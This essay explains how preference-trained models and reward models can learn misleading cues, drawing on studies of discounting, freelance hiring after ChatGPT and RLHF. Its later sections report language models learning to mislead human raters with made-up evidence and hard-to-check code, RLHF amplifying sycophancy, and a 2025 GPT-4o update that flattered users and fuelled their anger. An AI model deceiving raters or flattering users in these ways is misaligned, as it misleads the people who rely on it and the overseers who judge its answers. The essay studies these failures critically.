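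Other studies leave room for some stable dislike of losses. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports a λ of 1.25 to 1.45 in every condition, even though the stakes in one were 200 times larger than in another. People who were more loss-averse with known odds also tended to be more loss-averse with unknown odds. All the stakes were hypothetical. By contrast, Lejarraga and Hertwig cite a review of 24 studies with symmetric gambles, only four of which found loss-averse choices. They describe Walasek and Stewart's range effect as small but robust. A developer would be unwise to infer a person's λ from one set of answers, but the evidence does not establish that everyone's λ is 1.

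### Values that don't travel between contexts

Range can also distort what people learn by trial and error. In what researchers call range adaptation, a person rescales each reward by the best and worst rewards available in the same situation:

rescaled reward = (reward - worst) / (best - worst)

Imagine an arcade with two rooms. The machines in one room pay 10p and 2p a go, and the machines in the other pay £1 and 60p. A player rescales the payouts within each room, so that the better machine has a value of 1 and the worse one 0. This makes an 8p difference as easy to learn from as a 40p difference, and she soon picks the right machine in both rooms. But if the owner then puts the 10p machine next to the 60p machine, a player who relies entirely on her rescaled values chooses the 10p one.

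Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, found this trade-off in people. Adapting to the range improved their learning but also led to irrational preferences. The arcade example exaggerates the problem, since real players may rescale only partly.

A reward model trained on the arcade players' choices would also do badly. If players have only chosen between machines in the same room, their choices contain no information about how the 10p machine compares with the 60p one, and the model's ranking of the two will depend on its other assumptions. If the developer adds choices made after the move, the model will learn to reproduce the players' mistake.

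The preference may not be entirely a mistake. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) attributes such preferences to intrinsic rewards, the satisfaction people give themselves, for instance for picking the better option. On that account, the 10p machine gave the player satisfaction as well as money while it was the best in its room. A developer could not tell from her choices alone how much of that satisfaction she would still get after the move.

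### A discount for promises that fail

The same problem arises with delay. People generally value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. One reason may be that they dislike waiting. Another is that a later reward is less likely to arrive, since a debtor can default or a company can close its pension scheme in the meantime.

If a promised reward has a constant chance of disappearing in each short stretch of time, called the hazard rate and written h here, the probability that it survives for a time t is

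exp(-h × t)

If a delayed reward has the same chance of being lost each year (the hazard rate), someone who cares only about the expected reward should discount it by the same proportion every year. This is exponential discounting. But people and animals in experiments discount steeply at first and then more gently, along a curve closer to a hyperbola. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that this can be reasonable for someone who doesn't know the hazard rate.

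Suppose she thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, following an exponential distribution with a mean of k. The weight she gives to each possible rate h is then (1/k) × exp(-h/k). To find what the reward is worth, she averages the survival probability over all possible rates:

value(t) = ∫ (1/k) × exp(-h/k) × exp(-h × t) dh, for h from 0 to infinity

The two exponentials combine into exp(-h × (1/k + t)), whose integral is 1 / (1/k + t). Multiplying by 1/k gives

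value(t) = 1 / (1 + k × t)

This is exactly a hyperbola. With k at 0.1 a year, a benefit ten years away is worth 1 / (1 + 1), or half of the same benefit today. If she knew for certain that the rate was 0.1, it would be worth only 0.37. At forty years the two values are 0.20 and 0.02, which is a much larger ratio. The ratio grows because promises that survive for decades are mostly the ones that were safe all along, and the average includes the chance that hers is one of them.

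Now suppose that promises become certain, perhaps because a reliable third party holds the money until it is due. If she discounted future benefits only because promises might be broken, a benefit ten years away should now be worth its full amount to her. An assistant trained on her earlier choices would still value it at half, and might advise her to take £6,000 now over a guaranteed £10,000 in ten years. If promises instead became less reliable, the same assistant would be too patient.

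Hazard is probably not her only reason for discounting. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat doubt about being paid as an extra discount on top of pure time preference, the plain preference for having things sooner. If dislike of waiting alone would cut the value of a certain ten-year benefit to 0.8, the assistant's 0.5 is too low by three eighths instead of a half. She would have made the same choices before the change in either case, so the assistant cannot tell from those choices alone which correction to make.

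*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007) distinguishes a person's estimate of the chance that a delayed reward will arrive from her aversion to waiting for it. A developer could ask people for these estimates as well as recording their choices, then remove the part of their measured preference for earlier rewards that is due to doubt and keep the rest. This would work only as far as people can report their doubts accurately.

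### Why people change their minds as a date approaches

Sozou's model does not easily explain one of the best-known facts about impatience, that people's preferences reverse as a date approaches. In February, most people would supposedly rather spend seven hours on their tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 gets close, many would switch to the later date if they could. Similarly, some savers start putting money aside in January for Christmas, then spend it on a summer holiday.

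In 2005 Dasgupta and Maskin pointed out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, that a person should become more patient as the date of a promised reward approaches. The longer the reward survives, the more reason she has to think its hazard rate is low. In the example above, her average estimate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 a year after ten years without a failure.

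Their own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may strip both at any time. Blackberries have more calories but ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early. At the start, the chance of early ripening makes the blackberries more attractive. Each day without ripe fruit reduces that chance, and the bird loses more on the blackberries because they are the larger reward.

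Here is an example with invented numbers. The raspberries hold 100 calories and will be ripe by day 10, with a 40% chance of ripening earlier. The blackberries hold 125 and will be ripe by day 20, with an 80% chance of ripening earlier. For each, early ripening is equally likely at any time before its final date. The crows' hazard rate is 0.05 a day. On day 0 the blackberries are worth 72 expected calories and the raspberries 68, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 5, the two are worth almost the same. If neither has ripened just before day 10, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries 91. A bird that switches to the raspberries after day 5 therefore maximizes its expected calories.

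In Dasgupta and Maskin's account, animals evolved an urge to switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one because switching helped them in the situations they usually faced. The urge misleads them when the timing of the rewards is fixed, as it was in a series of experiments with pigeons. A pigeon could peck for a small amount of food soon or a larger amount later, and then had a chance to change its choice. Pecking a third key at the start removed that chance. Many birds that first chose the larger amount switched to the smaller one, while few switched the other way. Hardly any used the third key at first. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched, and many of them then chose the larger amount and got it.

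This is a clear case of an evolved tendency surviving alongside a learned way round it. A system trained on a pigeon's late choices would give it the small, early meal, while one trained on the same bird's use of the third key would keep the larger meal for it. People leave similar evidence when they save for Christmas in accounts they can't draw on until December. An assistant may learn more about someone's patience from such an account than from a summer of their spending, though this leaves open whether any goal lies behind the saver's impatience.

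### The trouble with ancestral explanations

The story about blackbirds is plausible, but Dasgupta and Maskin admit that it still needs a proper test. They grant that some species may never switch in this way, which would still fit their model because those species may usually face other kinds of decisions. Researchers would have to examine the decisions that a species actually faces, which they could do for blackbirds by recording when berries ripen and crows arrive, but not for the people of the distant past.

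Without such records, a theorist can easily choose the ancestral conditions that produce the behaviour they already know about. Sozou's model and Dasgupta and Maskin's model both explain discounting by uncertainty in an animal's surroundings, but they make opposite predictions about what happens as a reward approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin also mention other possible explanations, such as that animals may maximise the food they get per unit of time, or may discount because waiting uses energy.

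The shape of the discounting curve can't show whether evolution shaped how people discount, because Stewart and colleagues can produce roughly the same shape without any evolutionary history. They point out that almost all discounting studies use mostly short delays. If people judge each delay by its rank among those in the study, this choice of delays would be enough to make the curve steep at first and flat later.

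So a developer shouldn't disregard someone's impatience as a leftover from a more dangerous age, because that person may simply dislike waiting. But researchers can test a more modest claim without assuming anything about our ancestors, namely that people wait less when they have reason to doubt that the reward will come.

### Children who have met an unreliable adult

In the marshmallow task, a child can eat one marshmallow now or get a second one by waiting. The task is famous as a measure of self-control, but in 2013 Celeste Kidd and two colleagues reported that children gave up sooner if they had just dealt with an unreliable adult rather than a reliable one. The experiment was small, so similar later studies matter more than usual.

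*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (2018) supports the idea with three- and four-year-olds, who could wait up to 15 minutes. Children in the baseline group waited an average of 12 minutes and 14 seconds. Two other groups had experienced failed commitments, and both waited significantly less time than the baseline group. They averaged 8 minutes and 55 seconds if the failures had led to bad outcomes, and 6 minutes and 34 seconds if the outcomes had been good.

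Without the group that had good outcomes, disappointment could explain the result, since a child who has just lost out may be upset and want her marshmallow at once. But the children in that group waited no longer than those with bad outcomes, as one would expect if what mattered was whether people kept their promises.

Four-year-olds also waited about three minutes longer on average than three-year-olds, so some of what the task measures does seem to come from the child.

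A partner's promise can also help children delay gratification. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025), five- and six-year-olds who took part online with a partner waited longer, and more of them lasted the full ten minutes, when the partner had promised to wait than when the partner had sounded unsure. The younger children in particular seldom lasted the full ten minutes when the partner sounded unsure.

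These experiments change how much a child trusts someone without changing how much she likes marshmallows, which makes them better evidence than any curve fitted to choices. But they cover only waits of a few minutes for sweets, which are very different from an adult's decision about a pension. They also don't show how quickly a child becomes willing to wait again once she meets reliable adults.

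## Employers who relied on tailored job applications

An employer who posts a small programming job on the freelance site Freelancer.com may get dozens of applications from people she has never worked with. Until late 2022, she could learn something from whether an applicant had written about her job or pasted in a standard letter. Language models then let applicants produce tailored letters with almost no effort. The site records who applied, who got the job and how it went, so researchers could compare how useful tailoring was as a cue before and after applicants could use AI to do it.

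### Why a letter could reveal ability

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signalling in 1973. An employer can't observe how able an applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be good. But if some action is easier for able workers than for others, able workers will do more of it, and employers can use it to tell them apart, even if the action isn't useful in itself.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply this theory to job applications. They write the cost of putting effort e into an application as

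cost = e² / (2 × exp(a))

where a is the worker's ability. In the simplest case, each extra unit of effort adds the same amount, g, to what she can expect to earn. She keeps going until another unit would cost her more than g, which happens at

e = g × exp(a)

A worker whose ability is one unit higher therefore puts in about 2.7 times as much effort. The less able worker could write an equally tailored letter, but it wouldn't be worth the effort to her. An employer who prefers tailored letters will tend to hire more able workers, even if she has never thought about why.

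With a language model, both workers can send a tailored letter with almost no effort. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) points out that better applications then don't necessarily lead to better selection.

### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert's data cover about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Each applicant names a price, called a bid, and writes a short proposal that serves as a cover letter.

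To measure tailoring, they had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal and give 0, 1 or 2 points for each answer. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, but a proposal got no points on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The final score ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

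They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, this time averaged less than a minute and a half, so the cue employers relied on took very little work to produce.

| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in a bid that helped a worker as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
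| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish for each extra point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | none |

Before ChatGPT, the standard deviation of scores, which measures how much they usually vary, was about 3 points. The average bid was about $149, so employers gave tailoring a lot of weight.

Employers on this site cared mainly about the part of an application that took effort for each separate job. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on the tailoring questions was worth about $27, compared with less than $7 on the general ones. One piece of evidence for the alternative, that employers simply liked good writing, is an earlier experiment by Emma Wiles and two colleagues, in which help with writing résumés led employers to hire more of the applicants. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that this result is hard to reconcile with Spence's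 theory.

The last row of the table compares tailoring with how the work turned out. The effect was well below its earlier level, even allowing for the smaller number of completed jobs in the later period. This row covers only workers who got the job, so it can't show how the rejected ones would have done. Effort still predicted good work, but tailoring was no longer a reliable sign of effort. In both periods, a worker who spent twice as long on her application was about 3 percentage points more likely to finish with five stars.

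The timing suggests that AI was responsible. Average tailoring, adjusted for differences between workers, was stable before ChatGPT and jumped when the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Before ChatGPT, applications that scored three points higher on tailoring were 30% to 40% more likely to get the job. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT came out and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its tool.

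### The launch of the site's writing tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) looked more closely at this launch. Without warning, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that drafted a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers couldn't see who had the tool or who had used it. The researchers had 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023 for jobs in two categories, internet marketing and the web-programming language PHP. To see how the tool changed proposals, they compared workers with and without access, using the 2.4 million applications from workers who were active both before and after the launch and whose access stayed the same. They measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in a proposal overlapped with those in the job post.

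Access to the tool raised average tailoring by about 19%. Workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had been using to choose. Cui and colleagues also estimate that access increased callbacks, meaning private chats with an employer before she decides, by 5%, but they don't consider this estimate robust. They also had to assume that the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, had stabilized by the time the tool appeared.

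The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. These figures only compare applications in the two job categories before and after the launch, because there was no group of employers unaffected by the tool. The drop appeared in the first month and lasted through the rest of the study.

Employers also gave less weight to tailoring in letters that workers wrote without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Workers may have used ChatGPT for some of the letters written without the tool, which the researchers couldn't observe. But workers who still wrote careful letters themselves probably lost some of the benefit of tailoring too.

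The link fell by 51% among experienced employers, who had hired someone for similar work in the previous three months, and by 28.5% among the others. The study doesn't show that the experienced employers adjusted sooner, only that they adjusted more. Their larger adjustment is surprising if people learn by keeping running totals of past success, as in Rieskamp's theory, because the cue had presumably worked for them more often. Most employers on the site also hire too rarely to learn much by trial and error.

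Unlike players in the stock-market games, employers could read about ChatGPT in the news and notice that their applicants had all started writing well. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers who knew what a normal set of applications looked like were better placed to notice the change.

Employers turned to work histories instead. The site gives each worker a reputation score based on past jobs and reviews, and the link between this score and callbacks grew by 22%, although its link with offers hardly changed. The switch to something harder to fake is some evidence that employers had wanted good workers all along rather than tailored letters.

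Both studies use data from the same site, so they cover only one market. But they measured tailoring in very different ways, and both found that employers came to rely on it much less.

### A hiring assistant trained on the earlier choices

Imagine that a developer had trained a hiring assistant in 2022 on these employers' choices. Galdin and Silbert's model of those choices has the same form as the formula behind reward models, extended to more than two options. Their estimates therefore show roughly what the assistant would have learned:

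score = 0.0967 × tailoring - 0.0105 × bid in dollars + other terms

The other terms cover things like reputation and country, and we can hold them equal here.

Proposals that workers wrote with the site's AI tool scored an average of 11.88 for tailoring, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. That difference of 6.72 points adds 0.65 to the score the assistant gives a proposal, as much as cutting the bid by $62. The assistant would therefore rank an average AI-written proposal with a bid of $160 above an average pre-ChatGPT proposal with a bid of $100. This might have been sensible in 2022, when a tailoring score of 12 usually meant that the worker had taken unusual trouble, but by 2024 the same score might only mean that she had used the AI tool.

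In 2024, employers' choices implied that the same gap was worth about $22 to them. The assistant would overvalue it by $40 compared with the employers it was supposed to serve. Even $22 may be too much, because the cue no longer predicted good work.

Among workers who used the tool, those who spent longer on an application tended to get lower tailoring scores. By Galdin and Silbert's estimates, a proposal that took two minutes would score about 2 points less than one sent after 15 seconds. The assistant would count this against the slower worker as much as a $19 higher bid, so it would tend to favour unedited drafts. Yet Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get the job when she spent longer editing an AI draft. This doesn't prove that the editing helped, since she may have spent more time on jobs that suited her.

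Training on results instead of choices wouldn't have prevented this if the results all came from before ChatGPT, because tailoring predicted five-star work then. For a similar reason, Galdin and Silbert decided against building their measure of tailoring from past hiring success, since what had predicted success depended on how the market worked at the time. Retraining on choices from 2024 would have helped only to the extent that employers had already adjusted by then.

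The developer might not notice the problem. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that researchers have judged the accuracy of AI résumé screeners by how well they match human ratings or an employer's past hires. An assistant that had learned the old rule could do very well on a test based on past hires.

This assistant is invented, and real screening tools may rely on quite different information, but presentation can still affect their decisions. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote résumés without changing the evidence of competence. They found that a model could be good at identifying stronger candidates and still change its decisions when only the presentation changed. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models prefer résumés they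 wrote to those written by people, even after controlling for the quality of the content. An applicant who happened to use the same model as the employer could therefore have an advantage that the employer never chose to give her.

### How much the adjustment repaired

The case for optimism is that the market coped. Cui and colleagues saw no clear change after the tool's launch in wages or in the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. Employers relied less on the failing cue within a month, so a developer who frequently retrained its model could have caught up with them fairly quickly. Employers adjusted much faster than one would expect from the laboratory games.

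But employers had not fully adjusted. In spring 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out, they still treated a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as worth about $15, although it no longer predicted that a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. They may have valued something that ratings don't capture, or they may have partly kept their old habit.

Even if employers had adjusted completely, they would not have recovered the lost information. An employer who ignores a useless letter avoids being misled by it, but she still knows less about the applicant than she would have when letters were informative.

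Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate how much this loss could matter. They fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT, then made proposals completely uninformative, so employers could judge workers only by their bids and visible facts such as reputation. In the simulated market, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so they did worse when price mattered more. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired weaker workers but paid them less.

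These results come from a simulation, not from observations of what happened on Freelancer.com. In the simulation, AI's only effect is to make letters worthless, but real letters kept some influence, and AI may also have changed the work itself. The researchers also couldn't measure workers' ability directly, so they inferred it from the effort workers put into applications and the amounts they bid. That inference works only if the model describes workers' behaviour correctly.

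In the real market, the lowest bidder won about 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, so hiring didn't simply become a contest over price. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because jobs also attracted about twice as many applicants afterwards. The simulation is more useful as a rough estimate of how much employers had been learning from proposals than as a description of today's market.

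The stable completion rates don't show that this loss was small, since a mediocre worker can complete a job too. Cui and colleagues also had only about five months of data after the launch, and they call their welfare findings preliminary.

Work histories don't help workers who have none. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied had not yet won a job on the site. A tailored letter had been one of the few ways they could stand out. Cui and colleagues warn that employers' shift towards reputation may favour established workers, and that letters could be harder to replace where applicants have no reviews, such as when they apply for their first jobs.

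### Essays for a master's programme

University admissions are another such market. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The programme banned AI-written essays, but a commercial detector flagged at least one essay from 56% of the applicants in 2025, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

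Essays improved after ChatGPT came out, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, but applicants who used AI were less likely to get in. After accounting for hundreds of other facts about each applicant, the researchers estimate that each AI-written essay reduced the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. The typical AI user submitted more than two, for a total reduction of about 3.5 points. Factors the researchers couldn't measure may explain part of this reduction.

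The programme didn't use a detector, so any penalty for AI use had to come from the readers' own suspicions. In an experiment, five admissions officers could tell AI-written essays from human ones better than chance, but far less accurately than the detector. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality. About half the essays in the sample were AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, about a third were human according to the detector.

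Employers on Freelancer.com began giving less weight to tailoring in general, while these officers marked down only the essays they suspected were written with AI. In both cases, someone who did her own writing could lose out. An assistant trained on the programme's decisions from before ChatGPT would probably make the opposite mistake and reward the extra polish, because stronger essays improved an applicant's chances in those decisions.

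Unlike the Freelancer.com data, the admissions data don't show how well the chosen people went on to do, so it is unclear how well the essays ever indicated who would be a good student, or how much AI has weakened them as an indicator. The officers may also have disliked AI-written essays partly because they saw them as rule-breaking, rather than because of what the essays suggested about ability.

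*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that evaluations that bar candidates from using AI could restore some of a signal's value. The master's programme had tried to achieve this by requiring applicants to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. To enforce such a rule, it would probably have to watch people write. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the researchers' results.

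## Raters who judge AI answers

When employers could no longer learn much from application letters, they could turn to work histories, but the people who rate chatbot answers for AI developers often have only the answers to go by. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these raters' comparisons and then use it to train the chatbot.

Raters rarely have time to check everything in an answer, so they also judge by how it reads. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Judging by these traits is sensible when the writer is a person.

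### What polish and agreement tell a reader

Length and fluency were signs of knowledge for the same reason that a tailored letter was a sign of ability. A mortgage lawyer could have written two fluent pages on mortgage law in an hour, while someone who knew nothing about the subject would have struggled to write them. Confidence can be informative too, because people stop listening to those who are often confidently wrong.

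Agreement is good evidence when two people reach their views separately. Suppose each is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Out of 100 questions, on average they are both right on 49 and both wrong on 9, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. If the second person repeats the first person's answers, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

A language model can write two fluent, confident pages on mortgage law in seconds, whether or not they are correct. If its training has rewarded agreement, its agreement with a claim is about as weak evidence for that claim as agreement from someone who repeats what she hears.

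Once every answer is fluent, raters can no longer use fluency to tell answers apart, but it doesn't mislead them. Length causes more trouble because answers still differ in it. A rater who favors longer answers may keep choosing them after extra length has stopped being a sign of a better answer, and the developer will train on her choices.

### How training enlarges a small bias

The workers on Freelancer.com weren't trying to make tailoring useless as a cue. RLHF puts more direct pressure on cues, because the developer trains the model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If raters have been rewarding confidence, the model becomes more confident. Raters may then compare its new answers, and the developer may use those comparisons to update the reward model and continue training.

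Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to a bias towards agreement. Sycophancy, as they use the word, is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each possible answer becomes

new probability = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

where r is the answer's score from the reward model, β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

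In an example with invented numbers, users state a mistaken belief, and before RLHF the model agrees with them 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Shown one answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, raters choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. With the same rater bias, the model agrees 27% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 5, and 94% when β is 10.

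If raters had instead chosen the correcting answer 60% of the time, training with a β of 5 would have cut agreement with mistakes from 20% to 3%. The result also depends on the model's starting rate. Even with the biased raters and the same β, a model that agreed with mistakes 1% of the time before training would reach only 7%.

Another round of comparisons doesn't fix this, because the raters still have the same bias. They also see fewer useful pairs, since only a pair with one agreeing and one correcting answer shows which kind they like better. If the developer pairs answers at random, about a third of the pairs are mixed in this way when the model agrees 20% of the time, and fewer than one in eight when it agrees 94% of the time.

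There is some evidence that people have such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Raters might like an answer that sounds supportive, or they might share the user's mistake. If the second explanation is important, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

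### Raters with three minutes to spend

Wen and colleagues ran an early controlled experiment on how RLHF affects raters' accuracy. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a standard collection, 34 tests on average.

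For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had started with 45 and, after a practice round, dropped those who did badly, especially anyone who agreed with the model blindly. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten to judge a program, which they could run on tests of their own. Raters earned more when they were right, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

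The reading model trained against one of two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two raters. The correlation between raters' verdicts and whether the program was correct was only 0.49.

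| Before and after RLHF | Reading, verdict-based reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers that raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

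The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. In the first column, raters ended up judging answers less accurately than chance.

The raters were making an effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so raters had little choice but to rely on the model's argument.

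After training, those arguments were more convincing at a quick look. The model had also made up evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it produced plausible statistics and defended the same option throughout.

The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test collection. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the collection, but its errors were easier to find.

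The researchers then repeated the training, this time rewarding the model only for correct answers, and had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters also approved far fewer additional wrong answers than after the original training. On the reading questions, the new reward did not improve the model's explanations, and many raters found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. A developer who chose between the two trained models by approval rate would probably have picked the less accurate one.

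### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the experiment made honest answers nearly impossible to learn. Wanting to build on the code, they noticed that their trained models gave the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code turned out to cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model received it. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't get the passage at all, so it could score arguments only by how convincing they sounded. Wen's first author told them that human judges in an earlier study hadn't been shown the whole story either, which the published paper hadn't mentioned.

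Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it fell slightly, from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

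They could afford to rerun only one of the three set-ups, and they did not repeat the part with human raters. The programming task has a milder version of the same flaw, since the code cut off the end of roughly a third of the problems.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models as misleading as the table shows, but it weakens the finding about people much less. The raters had the whole passage in front of them and still approved far more wrong answers once a model had trained on what sounds convincing. The rerun even supports the general argument about cues, because accuracy improved greatly once the reward model could compare an argument with the passage. Developers also use RLHF for questions that neither raters nor reward models can check, and the original experiment may be closer to reality for those.

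Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but with feedback from users, which they think differs in important ways from feedback from paid raters.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update went out on 24 and 25 April and made the model noticeably more eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about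 a day.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

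In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A user rates an answer right after reading it. If the answer encourages her to quit her job, she may like it that evening and regret quitting by the summer, but only her first reaction becomes training data.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The trial therefore relied on much the same cue as the training, and a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well on both.

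Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches, let behaviour and personality problems block a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and invite some users to try new models early and give direct feedback.

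This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. OpenAI published no figures for how much sycophancy rose, and it describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. The users who pressed the buttons were rating answers to their own questions, which is when Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest. But the episode can't test that conjecture, because so much else changed at the same time.

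It is also less clear here than in the reading task that people were using a cue at all, because someone who wants encouragement and gets it has what she wanted. The complaint is stronger when she wanted to know whether her business plan would work.

### How large the bias is in newer measurements

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

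The fault sometimes lies with the reward models rather than the raters. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one trait: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had people judge 100 pairs for each trait and compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models. The models' scores contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness.

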